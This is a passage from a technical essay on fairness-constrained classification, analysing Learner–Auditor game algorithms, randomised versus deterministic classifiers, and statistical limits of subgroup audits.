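In practice, algorithms stop at an approximate solution. Call a pair (D̂, λ̂) ν-approximate if neither player can gain more than ν by changing their choice. Suppose that D̂ exceeds the tolerance by e for some subgroup. Putting all of C on that subgroup would give the Auditor err(D̂) + Ce, so the current value of L is at least err(D̂) + Ce − ν. The Learner could switch to the optimal mixture, which satisfies every constraint and so costs at most OPT. The current value is therefore at most OPT + ν. Putting these together,

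$$\mathrm{err}(\hat D)+Ce\ \le\ \mathrm{OPT}+2\nu.$$

Two guarantees follow. The error of D̂ is at most 2ν above the optimum. And since two error rates can't differ by more than 1,

$$V(\hat D)\ \le\ \gamma+\frac{1+2\nu}{C}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues include the same extra term, with B in place of C, and so do Zhang and colleagues in their version for more than two labels.

The extra term is large at the values of C that people use. Kearns and colleagues chose C = 10 for their experiments because it seemed enough for approximate convergence, and noted that the theory gives no explicit guidance on choosing it. At C = 10 the term is at least 0.1, however precisely the algorithm solves the game, while the tolerances in those experiments were at most 0.029. If half the population is negative and a classifier's overall FPR is 10%, its violation cannot exceed 0.045, so every such classifier already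 meets a bound of γ + 0.1.

Software has kept this setting. In AIF360, a fairness toolkit that includes Kearns and colleagues' method, the user sets C. Lale, a library with an interface to that toolkit, defaults to C = 10 and γ = 0.01. SAP's `hana_ml.algorithms.pal.fair_ml.FairMLClassification`, a commercial tool with equal false-positive rates as one of its constraint options, instead has a default bound of 100. A bound of that size on the total would reduce the extra term to about 0.01.

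To prove that their algorithm works, Kearns and colleagues set C to 1/ν, so the extra term shrinks with ν. Under this guarantee, a designer would need C to be at least 500 to keep any excess over a tolerance of 0.02 to a tenth of that tolerance, or 0.002. A larger C also requires more rounds of computation for the same ν.

The guarantee is much looser than necessary because the 1 in the numerator is the largest possible difference between two error rates. In the four-cell example, OPT is 0.467 and no rule has an error below 0.40, so OPT exceeds any rule's error by at most 0.067. With C = 10, the excess is then at most 0.0067 + 0.2ν.

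Cotter and colleagues prove a sharper bound in *Two-Player Games*, and a version of it takes only a few lines. Let Λ be the total of the multipliers in the approximate solution. The constraints currently add at most Λe to L. If the Auditor put all of C on the worst-treated subgroup, they would add Ce, a gain of at least (C − Λ)e. But the Auditor cannot gain more than ν, so

$$e\ \le\ \frac{\nu}{C-\Lambda}\qquad\text{whenever }\Lambda<C.$$

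With C = 10, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that add up to 5/3, the excess is at most 0.0012. The general guarantee for the same values is 0.102.

The sharper bound helps only if Λ stays well below C. Cotter and colleagues show that it must do so, for a large enough C, whenever some classifier satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Flagging nobody does this for any positive γ, because its violations are all zero. At the approximate solution's prices, flagging nobody would cost the Learner its own error minus γΛ. If Λ were very large, the Learner could gain more than ν by switching to it. Working this through gives

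$$\Lambda\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{err}(\text{flag nobody})-\mathrm{err}(\hat D)+2\nu}{\gamma}.$$

In the four-cell example with ν = 0.01, this limits Λ to (0.50 − 0.40 + 0.02) / 0.02 = 6, so C = 10 is large enough. With Lale's default tolerance of 0.01, the argument guarantees that Λ is below 10 only if the classifier improves on the error of flagging nobody by less than about 10 percentage points. More accurate classifiers may need a larger C. At γ = 0 the argument gives no limit, because no classifier can then satisfy the constraints with slack.

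The Learner can find out whether a particular D̂ passes by auditing it directly and comparing V(D̂) with γ, without relying on any of these bounds. The result of a complete search replaces the guarantee for that data file.

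## Algorithms that alternate learning and auditing

The four-cell game is small enough to solve by hand. With real data, a computer has to approach the solution by playing many rounds, and whether this works depends on how the players use earlier rounds.

### Why replying to the last move fails

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, use Rock, Paper, Scissors as an example of a two-player game. A player's loss is 1 for a defeat, ½ for a draw and 0 for a win. If each player responds with the move that beats the other's last one, play cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Over a long run, however, each move makes up a third of the play, and mixing the moves in those proportions is the best strategy in this game.

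Averaging over a cycle does not always give the lowest-error mixture that passes the audit. In the four-cell game with C = 10 and γ = 0.02, the Learner cycles between "everyone except black men" and "only black men". The average over this cycle passes the audit with an error of 0.50, whereas the best passing mixture has an error of 0.467.

The Learner's mistake shows up as regret, which is the difference between what a player actually lost and what they would have lost with the best single choice in hindsight. Averaged over T rounds, the Learner's regret is

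$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(h_t,\lambda_t)\;-\;\min_h\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(h,\lambda_t).$$

In the cycle, L is 1.15 when the Learner flags everyone except black men and 1.05 when they flag only black men, an average of 1.10. If the Learner had played h₁ in every round, L would have alternated between −0.40 and 0.80, an average of 0.20. The regret is therefore 0.90 per round, however long the game lasts.

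### Why low regret is enough

In *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, Freund and Schapire describe a method that keeps regret low. The player gives each option a weight, reduces it after every round according to the loss that option would have caused, and picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. With N options, the average regret over T rounds is at most a constant times √(ln N / T), whatever the opponent does.

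Suppose that the Learner plays distributions D₁, …, D_T with average regret ε, and the Auditor gives the best reply λₜ to each. Write D̄ and λ̄ for the averages of their play. Then

$$\max_\lambda L(\bar D,\lambda)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\max_\lambda L(D_t,\lambda)\;=\;\frac1T\sum_t L(D_t,\lambda_t)\;\le\;\min_h L(h,\bar\lambda)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because an Auditor who must choose one set of multipliers for the whole run cannot do better than one who chooses afresh each round. The equality holds because λₜ is the best reply, and the next inequality is the definition of regret. The last inequality holds because the best mixture that satisfies the constraints always gives the Learner a loss of at most OPT. So the loss of D̄ is at most OPT + ε, even under the worst multipliers. The argument also works with the roles reversed, and if both players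 have regret, the two amounts add.

Only the players' average strategies have to converge. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) describes how strategies in continuous-time versions of weighted play keep returning close to where they started, a behaviour called Poincaré recurrence. The classifier from the last round may therefore violate the constraints badly, which is why these algorithms return a mixture of classifiers. The guarantee also requires the game to stay the same throughout. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that average strategies can fail to reach equilibrium when the payoffs change periodically, so the guarantee does not carry over to an algorithm whose data change between rounds.

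### Exponentiated gradient

Agarwal and colleagues give the low-regret method to the Auditor and let the Learner reply. The Auditor keeps a score θₖ for every constraint k, starting at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Turn the scores into multipliers with the formula below, where B is the paper's symbol for the multiplier bound C.
2. Train the Learner's best reply to these multipliers, a single classifier hₜ.
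3. Average all the classifiers and all the multipliers so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than ν by departing from the averages.
4. Otherwise, add η times the amount by which hₜ exceeds constraint k to θₖ, and start the next round.

$$\lambda_k=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

A multiplier tends to grow while the Learner keeps violating the corresponding constraint and to shrink while that constraint has slack. The 1 in the denominator acts as an extra constraint that no classifier can violate. If every real constraint has slack, all the scores fall and the multipliers move towards zero.

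The step size η involves a compromise. After t rounds, the most that either player could gain is at most

$$\frac{B\log(|K|+1)}{\eta t}+\eta\rho^2B,$$

where |K| is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier can miss a constraint's limit, in either direction. A small η makes the first term large because the Auditor learns slowly. A large η makes the second term large because the Auditor overreacts to each round. Setting η = ν/(2ρ²B) limits the second term to ν/2, and the first also falls to ν/2 after

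$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\log(|K|+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds. For equal false-positive rates between two groups, there are four constraints and ρ is at most 2. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the bound is about 26 million rounds. Size-weighted constraints allow a much smaller bound, because no violation can exceed 0.25. At γ = 0.02, ρ is at most 0.27 instead of 2, which makes the bound about 55 times smaller. The algorithm can also stop long before it reaches the bound, because step 3 measures the remaining gap directly.

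The bound on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. Kearns and colleagues used a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 18 protected attributes, which linear thresholds could divide into roughly 10⁴⁴ subgroups. Going from two groups to all of these would raise the bound only about 63-fold. But the Auditor would have to store and update a multiplier for every subgroup in each round, which no computer can do. Exponentiated gradient therefore suits a list of groups short enough to go through in full each round.

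The bound on the number of rounds also grows with the sample size, n. For most common classes of classifier, Agarwal and colleagues let B grow as √n and ν shrink as 1/√n to keep the optimisation error comparable to the sampling error. The bound then grows as n².

### Follow the perturbed leader

Kearns and colleagues avoid the long list by swapping the two players' roles. Their Auditor plays a best response, which involves only one subgroup at a time, and their Learner uses a low-regret method called follow the perturbed leader.

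The "leader" is the classifier with the lowest total loss so far. Always choosing the leader is risky. Suppose there are two classifiers, and in each round an opponent assigns a loss of 1 to the current leader and 0 to the other. The Learner then has a loss of 1 in every round, but the two totals stay almost equal, so using either classifier throughout would have given an average loss of only about ½ per round. Adding random noise to the totals prevents the opponent from knowing which classifier the Learner will choose, and makes the Learner's probability of choosing each classifier change gradually.

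The algorithm repeats these steps for T rounds:

1. Add up all the Auditor's past multipliers and convert the total into a cost of flagging each person.
2. Add a fresh random amount to each person's cost and train the classifier with the lowest total. Do this m times.
3. Audit the even mixture of these m classifiers. Put all of C on the worst-treated subgroup if it exceeds the tolerance, and otherwise set every multiplier to zero.

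After the last round, the algorithm picks a past round at random, adds new noise to the costs from that round and trains a classifier. It does this m times and returns a uniform mixture of the m classifiers. It has to sample because the noise defines a distribution over too many classifiers to write down.

Each classifier amounts to a list of n labels, and its cost is the sum of the costs of the people it flags. Because of this, the Learner's regret depends on the number of people, not on the number of classifiers. Kearns and colleagues show that it is at most 2n^(1/4)(1 + C)/√T per round. They set C = 1/ν, so the regret falls to about ν only when T is of order √n/ν⁴. Their exact choice is

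$$T=\frac{4\sqrt n\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\nu^4},$$

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For n = 1,994, ν = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives

$$T=\frac{4\times44.65\times3.69}{10^{-8}}\approx6.6\times10^{10},$$

or about 66 billion rounds. With ν = 0.1, it would be 6.6 million.

Each round also needs many classifiers. The formula for m contains the factor 4/ν⁴, which is 400 million at ν = 0.01, before logarithmic factors and a constant the paper doesn't specify. Multiplying 400 million by 66 billion gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ training runs, which would take around 800,000 years at a million runs per second. The theorem proves that the running time is polynomial, but nobody could run the algorithm with these settings.

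### Fictitious play

For their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used fictitious play, a method that George Brown proposed in 1949. In each round, both players reply to the average of everything the other has done:

1. Average the Auditor's past multipliers and train the classifier that is the best reply to them.
2. Audit the even mixture of all the Learner's past classifiers and put all of C on the worst-treated subgroup, or set every multiplier to zero if the mixture passes.
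3. Add both replies to the record.

The algorithm returns an equally weighted mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. Each round takes one training run and one audit. Between rounds, the Learner needs only a running total of each person's cost, and the Auditor needs only the share of past classifiers that flagged each person.

The table shows the first five rounds of the four-cell game, again with C = 10 and γ = 0.02. Play starts from h₁ with no multipliers, and the Auditor chooses black men when several groups tie. The last two columns describe the mixture after the Learner adds its new classifier.

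| Round | Learner's reply: flag | Auditor's reply | Error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black men and white women (h₁) | None | 0.400 | 0.060 |
| 1 | Black men and white women (h₁) | Black men, surplus | 0.400 | 0.060 |
| 2 | Everyone except black men | Black men, surplus | 0.450 | 0.047 |
| 3 | Everyone except black men | White women, surplus | 0.475 | 0.040 |
| 4 | Black women and white men | White women, surplus | 0.500 | 0.020 |
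| 5 | Black women and white men | None | 0.517 | 0.027 |

After round 4 the mixture passes the audit but is no more accurate than flagging nobody. The Learner is still reacting to multipliers from earlier rounds, which overshoot in round 5 and leave black men with a shortfall beyond the tolerance. As the record grows, each new reply moves the average less.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play reaches equilibrium in the limit, but her proof doesn't give a number of rounds after which a user can stop. Kearns and colleagues mention a conjecture that it converges quickly under fairly general conditions, and cite a 2014 paper by Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan that gives a counterexample to a strong version of the conjecture. Although its guarantee is weaker, fictitious play needs much less computation per round and has no random sampling to add variation between runs.

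| | Exponentiated gradient | Follow the perturbed leader | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the multipliers | The Auditor, one for every constraint | The Auditor, all on one subgroup per round | The Auditor, all on one subgroup per round |
| Cost per round | Two training runs, including one for the stopping test, and a pass through all constraints | m training runs and one audit | One training run and one audit |
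| Guarantee | Within ν after at most 4ρ²B² log(\|K\|+1)/ν² rounds | With probability 1 − δ, error within ν of the best and violations within γ + O(ν) after 4√n ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds | Equilibrium in the limit |
| Returned classifier | Even mixture of one classifier per round | Even mixture of m newly sampled classifiers | Even mixture of one classifier per round |

### When the players make mistakes

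All three guarantees assume that the Learner has a perfect oracle, a program that always finds the lowest-cost classifier in its class. The two algorithms for large families of subgroups assume the same of the Auditor. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that such oracles "do not exist in practice". Like their Auditor, their Learner uses linear regression. It fits one formula to the costs of label 0 and another to the costs of label 1, then gives each person the label with the lower predicted cost.

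Boubekraoui and colleagues prove a version of the exponentiated-gradient guarantee for an imperfect Learner, whose replies may each be up to τ worse than the best one. The final gap is then at most τ plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T, so extra rounds cannot remove the part of the bound that comes from poor training. The stopping test may also miss the problem, because it uses the same training program to estimate how much the Learner could gain. If the program misses a better classifier, the test underestimates the gap.

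A weak Auditor mainly affects fairness. Suppose that the Learner has low regret ε and the Auditor replies to each Dₜ, as in follow the perturbed leader. Let κ be the average amount by which the violation the Auditor finds falls short of the largest violation above the tolerance. The earlier chain of inequalities then gives

$$\mathrm{err}(\bar D)+Ce\;\le\;\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon+C\kappa,$$

where e is the amount by which D̄ exceeds the tolerance. Since error rates differ by at most 1, e is at most (1 + ε)/C + κ. The missed violations pass straight into the fairness guarantee, and raising C does not reduce them. Accuracy does not suffer, provided that the Auditor penalises only violations that really exceed the tolerance. In that case, the penalties are never negative, and the error of D̄ is still at most OPT + ε.

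The four-cell game is an extreme case. Regression on race and sex misses the violations under h₁, so an Auditor who relies on it sets every multiplier to zero, and the Learner replies with h₁ again. Every round is the same, so the run appears to converge immediately, with an error of 0.40 and no reported violation. Stable curves are therefore weak evidence of fairness when the same heuristic produces both the multipliers and the measurements.

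A stronger search could replace the heuristic, but the Auditor would have to run it in every round. In Němeček and colleagues' tests of mixed-integer optimisation, ten minutes per search was enough for conjunctions. At that rate, 6,000 rounds would take about 42 days. A designer could instead use regression for most rounds and run the stronger search on the resulting mixture. If that search finds a subgroup that regression missed, the Auditor can put C on it and play can continue.

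### Later changes to the steps

Boubekraoui and colleagues extend exponentiated gradient to tasks with more than two labels. Each person has a weight for every label, computed from the true label and the current multipliers, instead of a single cost of flagging. The Learner trains on the label with the largest positive weight, or on the true label if no weight is positive. The Auditor can also enforce several fairness criteria at once, with all their multipliers sharing one bound.

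The option they call "combined parity" requires both demographic parity and equalised odds. These criteria conflict when the trait is more common in some groups. In the four-cell example, 60% of black men and 40% of black women have the trait. If both groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and the same FPR, demographic parity requires

$$0.6\,\mathrm{TPR}+0.4\,\mathrm{FPR}=0.4\,\mathrm{TPR}+0.6\,\mathrm{FPR},$$

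which is possible only if TPR = FPR. The classifier would then flag people with and without the trait at the same rate. Combined constraints are therefore useful only with some tolerance, and the algorithm cannot decide how much of each criterion to give up.

Zhang and colleagues change how both players move. Training a neural network to completion in every round requires a lot of computation, so their Learner takes a few gradient steps on a cross-entropy loss with weights that depend on the multipliers. They call this loss "calibrated" because minimising it over all possible scoring functions leads to the same decisions as the best reply. After each round, the Auditor adds the step size times the signed violation to each constraint's signed multiplier, then moves the multiplier towards zero by the step size times the tolerance. A multiplier at zero therefore stays there until the violation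 exceeds the tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues bound the gap by the Learner's average training error plus a term proportional to √(K/T), where K is the number of constraints and T is the number of rounds. Keeping that term constant requires T to grow in proportion to K. Going from two groups to the 56 million conjunctions in the largest census example would multiply the required rounds by 28 million, compared with a factor of about 12 for exponentiated gradient. So although training takes less computation, the guarantee is much worse for large families of subgroups. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their criteria may not address intersectional harms.

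Faster convergence is possible in principle. *Fast and Furious Learning* cites algorithms whose regret falls as log T / T, instead of the usual 1/√T, when both players use them. Cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds at the 1/√T rate, but far fewer at the log T / T rate. None of the three algorithms in the table uses this approach.

A flexible enough Learner can also leave the Auditor with nothing to penalise. If a neural network labels every training example correctly, its FPR is zero in every subgroup and all the multipliers stay at zero, but it may still make errors on new people. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained networks on a dataset of face images and found that equalised odds carried over to new data much less well than accuracy, with a difference between training and test data more than ten times as large.

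Their remedy changes the Learner's loss. During training, the correct label's score must exceed the others by a margin, which can be larger for small subgroups. This moves the decision boundary further from the groups with the fewest examples, whose new members are most likely to fall on the wrong side. The adjustment works with existing fair-learning methods and requires the protected attribute only during training.

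## What a randomised classifier's average hides

The algorithms in the previous section return a mixture of classifiers that satisfies the fairness constraints on average over its draws. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees use expected values taken over both the choice of person and the choice of classifier. But people are affected only by the classifiers actually drawn, and these can treat groups far less equally than the mixture does on average.

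### One draw for everybody, or one for each person

In the four-cell example, h₁ flags every black man and every white woman. Suppose h₂ does the opposite and flags every black woman and every white man, and D draws each classifier half the time.

| | h₁ | h₂ | Even mixture, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, black men and white women | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| FPR, black women and white men | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
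| Overall FPR | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Largest violation | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Error rate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The mixture is useless as a predictor, but it passes an audit at zero tolerance.

An agency could draw one classifier when it installs the system and use it for everybody. Both possible classifiers have a violation of 0.06, so there would be a disparity either way, and the draw would determine only which cells it harms. If the agency instead drew a new classifier for each person, the system would wrongly flag about half of the negatives in every cell, including about 20 of the 40 negative black men.

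As before, pᵢ is the probability that D flags person i. For a group g with m negatives, the variance of the realised FPR is

$$\sum_h D(h)\bigl(\mathrm{FPR}(h,g)-\mathrm{FPR}(D,g)\bigr)^2\quad\text{with one draw for everybody,}$$

$$\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i\in g,\;y_i=0}p_i(1-p_i)\;\le\;\frac1{4m}\quad\text{with one draw per person.}$$

The variance of a group's false-positive rate is guaranteed to shrink as the group grows only if a classifier is drawn separately for each person. For black men, the standard deviation with a single draw is 0.5, regardless of the group's size. With a draw per person, it is 0.079 for 40 negatives and 0.0025 for 40,000. An agency that drew a new classifier every working day would fall in between, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 after 250 days with similar caseloads.

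Fresh draws can give less equal results than a single draw. If every classifier in the mixture satisfies the constraints by itself, a single draw always passes, while fresh draws add noise. A designer can check whether every classifier does so by auditing each one.

The most accurate mixture at γ = 0.02 uses h₁ one time in three and otherwise flags nobody. Its expected violation is exactly 0.02, which leaves no room for noise. If the classifier draws separately for each person, black men's surplus exceeds the tolerance in roughly half of all runs, though usually by only a few people. If it draws once for everybody, the violation is 0.06 one time in three and zero otherwise. A designer who wants the actual decisions to pass therefore needs to aim for an expected violation below the tolerance, and even that may not be enough with a single draw.

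### What the decisions reveal to an auditor

Suppose the agency has drawn h₁ from D for everybody and the Auditor sees only the decisions. The Auditor finds a violation of 0.06 and returns a certificate. The certificate correctly describes how the system treated people, although D has an expected violation of zero. More records would not reveal D, because they all come from the same draw and would look the same if the agency had chosen h₁ deliberately.

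When each person gets a separate draw, the observed decisions estimate D's rates, but with noise. In a file of 400 people, the even mixture gives black men a signed violation that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.007. By chance, it would exceed a tolerance of 0.01 in either direction about 15% of the time. Confidence bounds can account for this noise.

An auditor can estimate pᵢ, the probability that person i is labelled positive, more precisely by submitting the same record repeatedly, provided that each query triggers a new draw. If pᵢ is 0.5, two answers differ half the time, and 100 answers estimate pᵢ with a standard error of 0.05. Averaging k answers for each person divides the variance from the draws by k, but it does not reduce the error from sampling people. If the system draws one classifier and keeps it, repeated queries all return the same label.

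The auditor also has to know whether the test and live systems draw classifiers the same way. A test system that draws a new one for each query could show equal false-positive rates while the live system applies h₁ to everyone.

### Objections to deciding by chance

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) lists several practical objections to randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier can give the same person different results at different times, which conflicts with the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. It is also harder to debug, test and visualise. Logging the draws would make each decision reproducible but would not give a satisfying reason for it. A wrongly flagged black man could learn that h₁ flagged him, that h₂ would have cleared him, and that he got h₁ by chance.

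People can also exploit a classifier that makes a new random draw for each attempt by trying repeatedly. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that stops 99% of messages. If it draws independently each time, a spammer who sends 100 copies of a message has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With 300 copies, the chance is 95%.

Reapplying can also undo parity. Suppose every negative in one group has a 50% chance of being flagged, while in another group the system always flags half of the negatives and never flags the rest. Both groups have an FPR of 50%. If people may apply twice and one clear result is enough, the rate falls to 25% in the first group and stays at 50% in the second. An audit of single decisions would miss this difference.

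Deterministic rules, like randomised ones, can treat similar people differently. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) points out that two people just on either side of a fixed boundary get completely different outcomes. It also argues that a random choice among classifiers is harder to game, because an applicant would have to learn about the whole set and the probability of each. This hinders people who adjust their features to cross a known boundary, but it does not stop someone from resubmitting the same application until a draw goes their way.

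Randomising can make a classifier treat similar people more alike if its probabilities change gradually from one person to the next. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies classifiers whose subjects may change their features to get a better result. In one experiment, randomising reduced a measure of unequal treatment between similar people from 3.16 to 0.56. The F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The gap between groups' rates of positive decisions rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.48, so treating similar people more alike did not by itself make the groups more equal.

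A stronger defence of randomisation is that fairness sometimes requires a lottery for scarce goods. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's account of claims, in which a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they receive it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser at least a real chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". People with stronger claims should get better odds, but someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance.

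Jain and colleagues add that predictions of who deserves a good are uncertain, and that a fixed rule makes the same mistakes every time. This matters most when many institutions use the same rule. The paper cites a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software, so one model's error could shut a candidate out of many jobs.

The argument carries over only partly to false positives. A person without the trait has a claim not to be flagged, and clearing one such person doesn't usually require flagging another. Repeated screening also affects burdens differently from benefits. Suppose ten agencies screen the same people and each wrongly flags half of those without the trait. If the agencies share a fixed rule, the same half receives all ten flags and the other half receives none. If each agency draws independently for each person, only one in 1,024 receives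 all ten flags, but only one in 1,024 receives none. Independent draws are therefore better for job applicants who need a single offer, but with wrongful arrests, where even one is a serious harm, they spread that harm to almost everyone without the trait.

### Arbitrariness without a deliberate lottery

A deterministic classifier can be arbitrary too, because training often depends on a random seed, a number that sets the computer's random choices. Models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate but disagree about particular people. This disagreement is called predictive multiplicity. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, tested whether fairness methods reduce it. They trained ten baseline models with different seeds and applied several fairness methods to each, including the one by Agarwal and colleagues.

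In a task predicting student performance, the baseline models mostly agreed. After a fairness intervention, predictions stayed consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. On data from Brazilian college entrance exams, the methods cut the average gap in true- and false-positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Neither the gap nor the accuracy measures the added disagreement. With Agarwal and colleagues' method, scores became more consistent for half of the people and much less consistent for the rest.

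Adding a fairness constraint can increase the number of equally good models, and so the room for disagreement between them. Long and colleagues show this with a single cut-off on one feature. Without the constraint, one cut-off is best, but it breaks the fairness limit. Two other cut-offs, one on each side of it, satisfy the limit with equal error, so the choice between them is arbitrary. In their experiments, the amount of disagreement depended on the fairness method, and one method produced models that agreed on 90% of people.

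Arbitrariness can also affect some groups more than others. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that, in a dataset of face images, the share of people with inconsistent predictions was twice as high in the Asian group as in any other racial group. A constraint that equalised accuracy increased multiplicity further. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) considers arbitrariness a particular concern in law and medicine, where a person often gets one high-stakes decision and has no equivalent alternative.

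When Long and colleagues averaged the scores of 30 fairness-constrained models on the exam data, disagreement between such averages fell to the baseline level. The fairness gaps stayed small, although no theorem guarantees this.

Most of this evidence concerns models' outputs, but a human may make the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that researchers have largely not tested whether arbitrary differences between models affect human decisions. It describes a field experiment in college admissions that randomly selects which of two equally accurate models provides the score a reviewer sees. An auditor could use the same design to measure how much a deployed classifier's randomisation affects reviewers' decisions.

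### Ways back to a deterministic rule

How much accuracy a deterministic rule loses depends partly on how many people look identical to the classifier. For classifiers that may use the protected attribute, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) prove in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* that the most accurate randomised classifier with equal FPRs applies a threshold to each person's probability of having the trait, with a lottery for people exactly on the threshold. If hardly anyone shares a score, almost no lottery is needed. In an example with demographic parity, everybody in one group has identical features, so a deterministic rule must accept all of them or none. Its best error is 1/2, compared with 3/8 with a lottery.

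Agarwal and colleagues also offer a grid-search version of their method, which tries a grid of multiplier values, trains the Learner's best reply to each and picks one of the resulting classifiers. Equalised odds needs a two-dimensional grid for two groups and a six-dimensional grid for four, which means a million training runs at ten values per dimension. Equalising only false-positive rates across four groups would need three dimensions and 1,000 runs. Grid search is therefore impractical for thousands of subgroups. In the experiments with two groups, it sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data, but its results on test data closely matched those of the randomised version. Deng and colleagues preferred grid search for large neural networks because the randomised version has to store every model it might draw.

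The simplest way to convert the randomised classifier D into a deterministic one is to flag everyone whose probability of a flag under D exceeds one half. If that probability is 51% for everybody, the new rule flags everybody. The threshold can also make false-positive rates less equal across subgroups. A mixture that draws h₁ 51% of the time and h₂ 49% has an expected violation of only 0.0012, but the threshold turns it into h₁, which has a violation of 0.06.

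A hash function turns a person's features into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same features. Cotter and colleagues scale this number to lie between 0 and 1 and flag the person if D's probability of flagging them is at least as large as the number. Resubmitting an unchanged record therefore gives the same result, and across many different people the results resemble those of a separate random draw for each person.

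Hashing works only if people's features differ. In the four-cell example, a hash of race and sex gives all black men the same number, so their FPR must be 0 or 1. Adding a case number to the hash would separate them, but a returning applicant would get a new case number and therefore another draw.

Hashing can also separate people who are almost identical. For example, a spammer could change only the spaces in a blocked message and try again. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that this defect can be nearly as bad as possible. When all probabilities are close to one half, the rule treats two similar people differently about half the time.

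Wu and colleagues also analyse a rule that draws a single random threshold r and flags everyone whose probability is at least r. Two people get different labels only if r falls between their probabilities, so people with similar probabilities usually get the same result. But because r determines every decision, group rates can vary much more from one draw to the next than under hashing.

Parity at every r requires the negatives in each group to have the same distribution of probabilities of being flagged, not just the same average. Under the even mixture of h₁ and h₂, everybody has a probability of one half, so a single threshold flags either everyone or nobody, and the violation is zero either way. The mixture that uses h₁ one time in three and otherwise flags nobody gives a much less equal result. The table shows how each method affects this mixture.

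| Method | Error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw per person, expected | 0.467 | 0.02 |
| One draw for everybody, or one random threshold | 0.40 one time in three, otherwise 0.50 | 0.06 one time in three, otherwise 0 |
| Fixed threshold of one half | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grid search, accepting only rules that pass | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hash of race and sex | 0.40, 0.45 or 0.50 | 0.06, 0.08 or 0 |
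| Hash that includes a case number | About 0.467 | About 0.02 |

Wu and colleagues propose a compromise called locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar people the same number and so the same threshold. The designer has to choose a suitable measure of similarity. Cotter and colleagues' alternative, variable binning, sorts people into clusters and divides each cluster among the classifiers in proportion to their probabilities in D.

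Cotter and colleagues compared three deterministic replacements for a randomised classifier: fixed thresholds, hashing and variable binning. They used six datasets, each with one protected group. The classifiers had to match true-positive rates between that group and the whole population at several false-positive rates. On law-school test data, the fixed threshold changed the fairness measure by 0.11, compared with 0.03 for hashing and 0.02 for variable binning. Hashing and variable binning stayed within 0.03 of the randomised classifier on all six datasets. The fixed threshold did poorly on three datasets but almost exactly matched the randomised classifier on COMPAS.

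The guarantee for hashing is very weak when there are many subgroups. To keep two groups' FPRs within 0.01 of their expected values with 95% probability, the bound requires about 100,000 equally filled clusters in each group. For 56 million subgroups, it requires 2.8 trillion in each. The bound is loose because it assumes only that the numbers for any two clusters are independent. If all draws were fully independent, a standard bound would need only about 108,000 negatives in each of the 56 million subgroups. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) develops related bounds for a deterministic predictor that must stay close to a randomised one on several populations at once. A designer can also audit the finished rule directly and, if it fails, draw a new hash function.

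## What an audit on a finite sample can establish

Suppose a classifier's false-positive rate is exactly 20% in every group, and an auditor compares 1,000 separate groups with 50 negatives each. A typical group has 10 false positives, but some have more by chance. About 31 groups will have an observed rate of 32% or higher, and there is a 61% chance that at least one will have a rate of 40% or higher, double the true rate. An auditor who reported only the worst group would be reporting a disparity produced by chance.

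The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, an auditor who wants to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5% can allow each group only 0.005%. A group of 50 negatives then needs at least 23 false positives, a rate of 46%, before the auditor reports it. A group whose true rate is 40% will reach that threshold only 23% of the time, so the correction prevents most false alarms but also causes the auditor to miss most real disparities of this size.

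### A margin of error for every subgroup at once

Kearns and colleagues weight each group's disparity by the group's size, which makes the problem much smaller. In a file of 100,000 people, half of them negatives, a group that by chance has 20 false positives among its 50 negatives has α = 0.0005 and β = 0.20. Its violation, αβ, is 0.0001, far below any tolerance in use.

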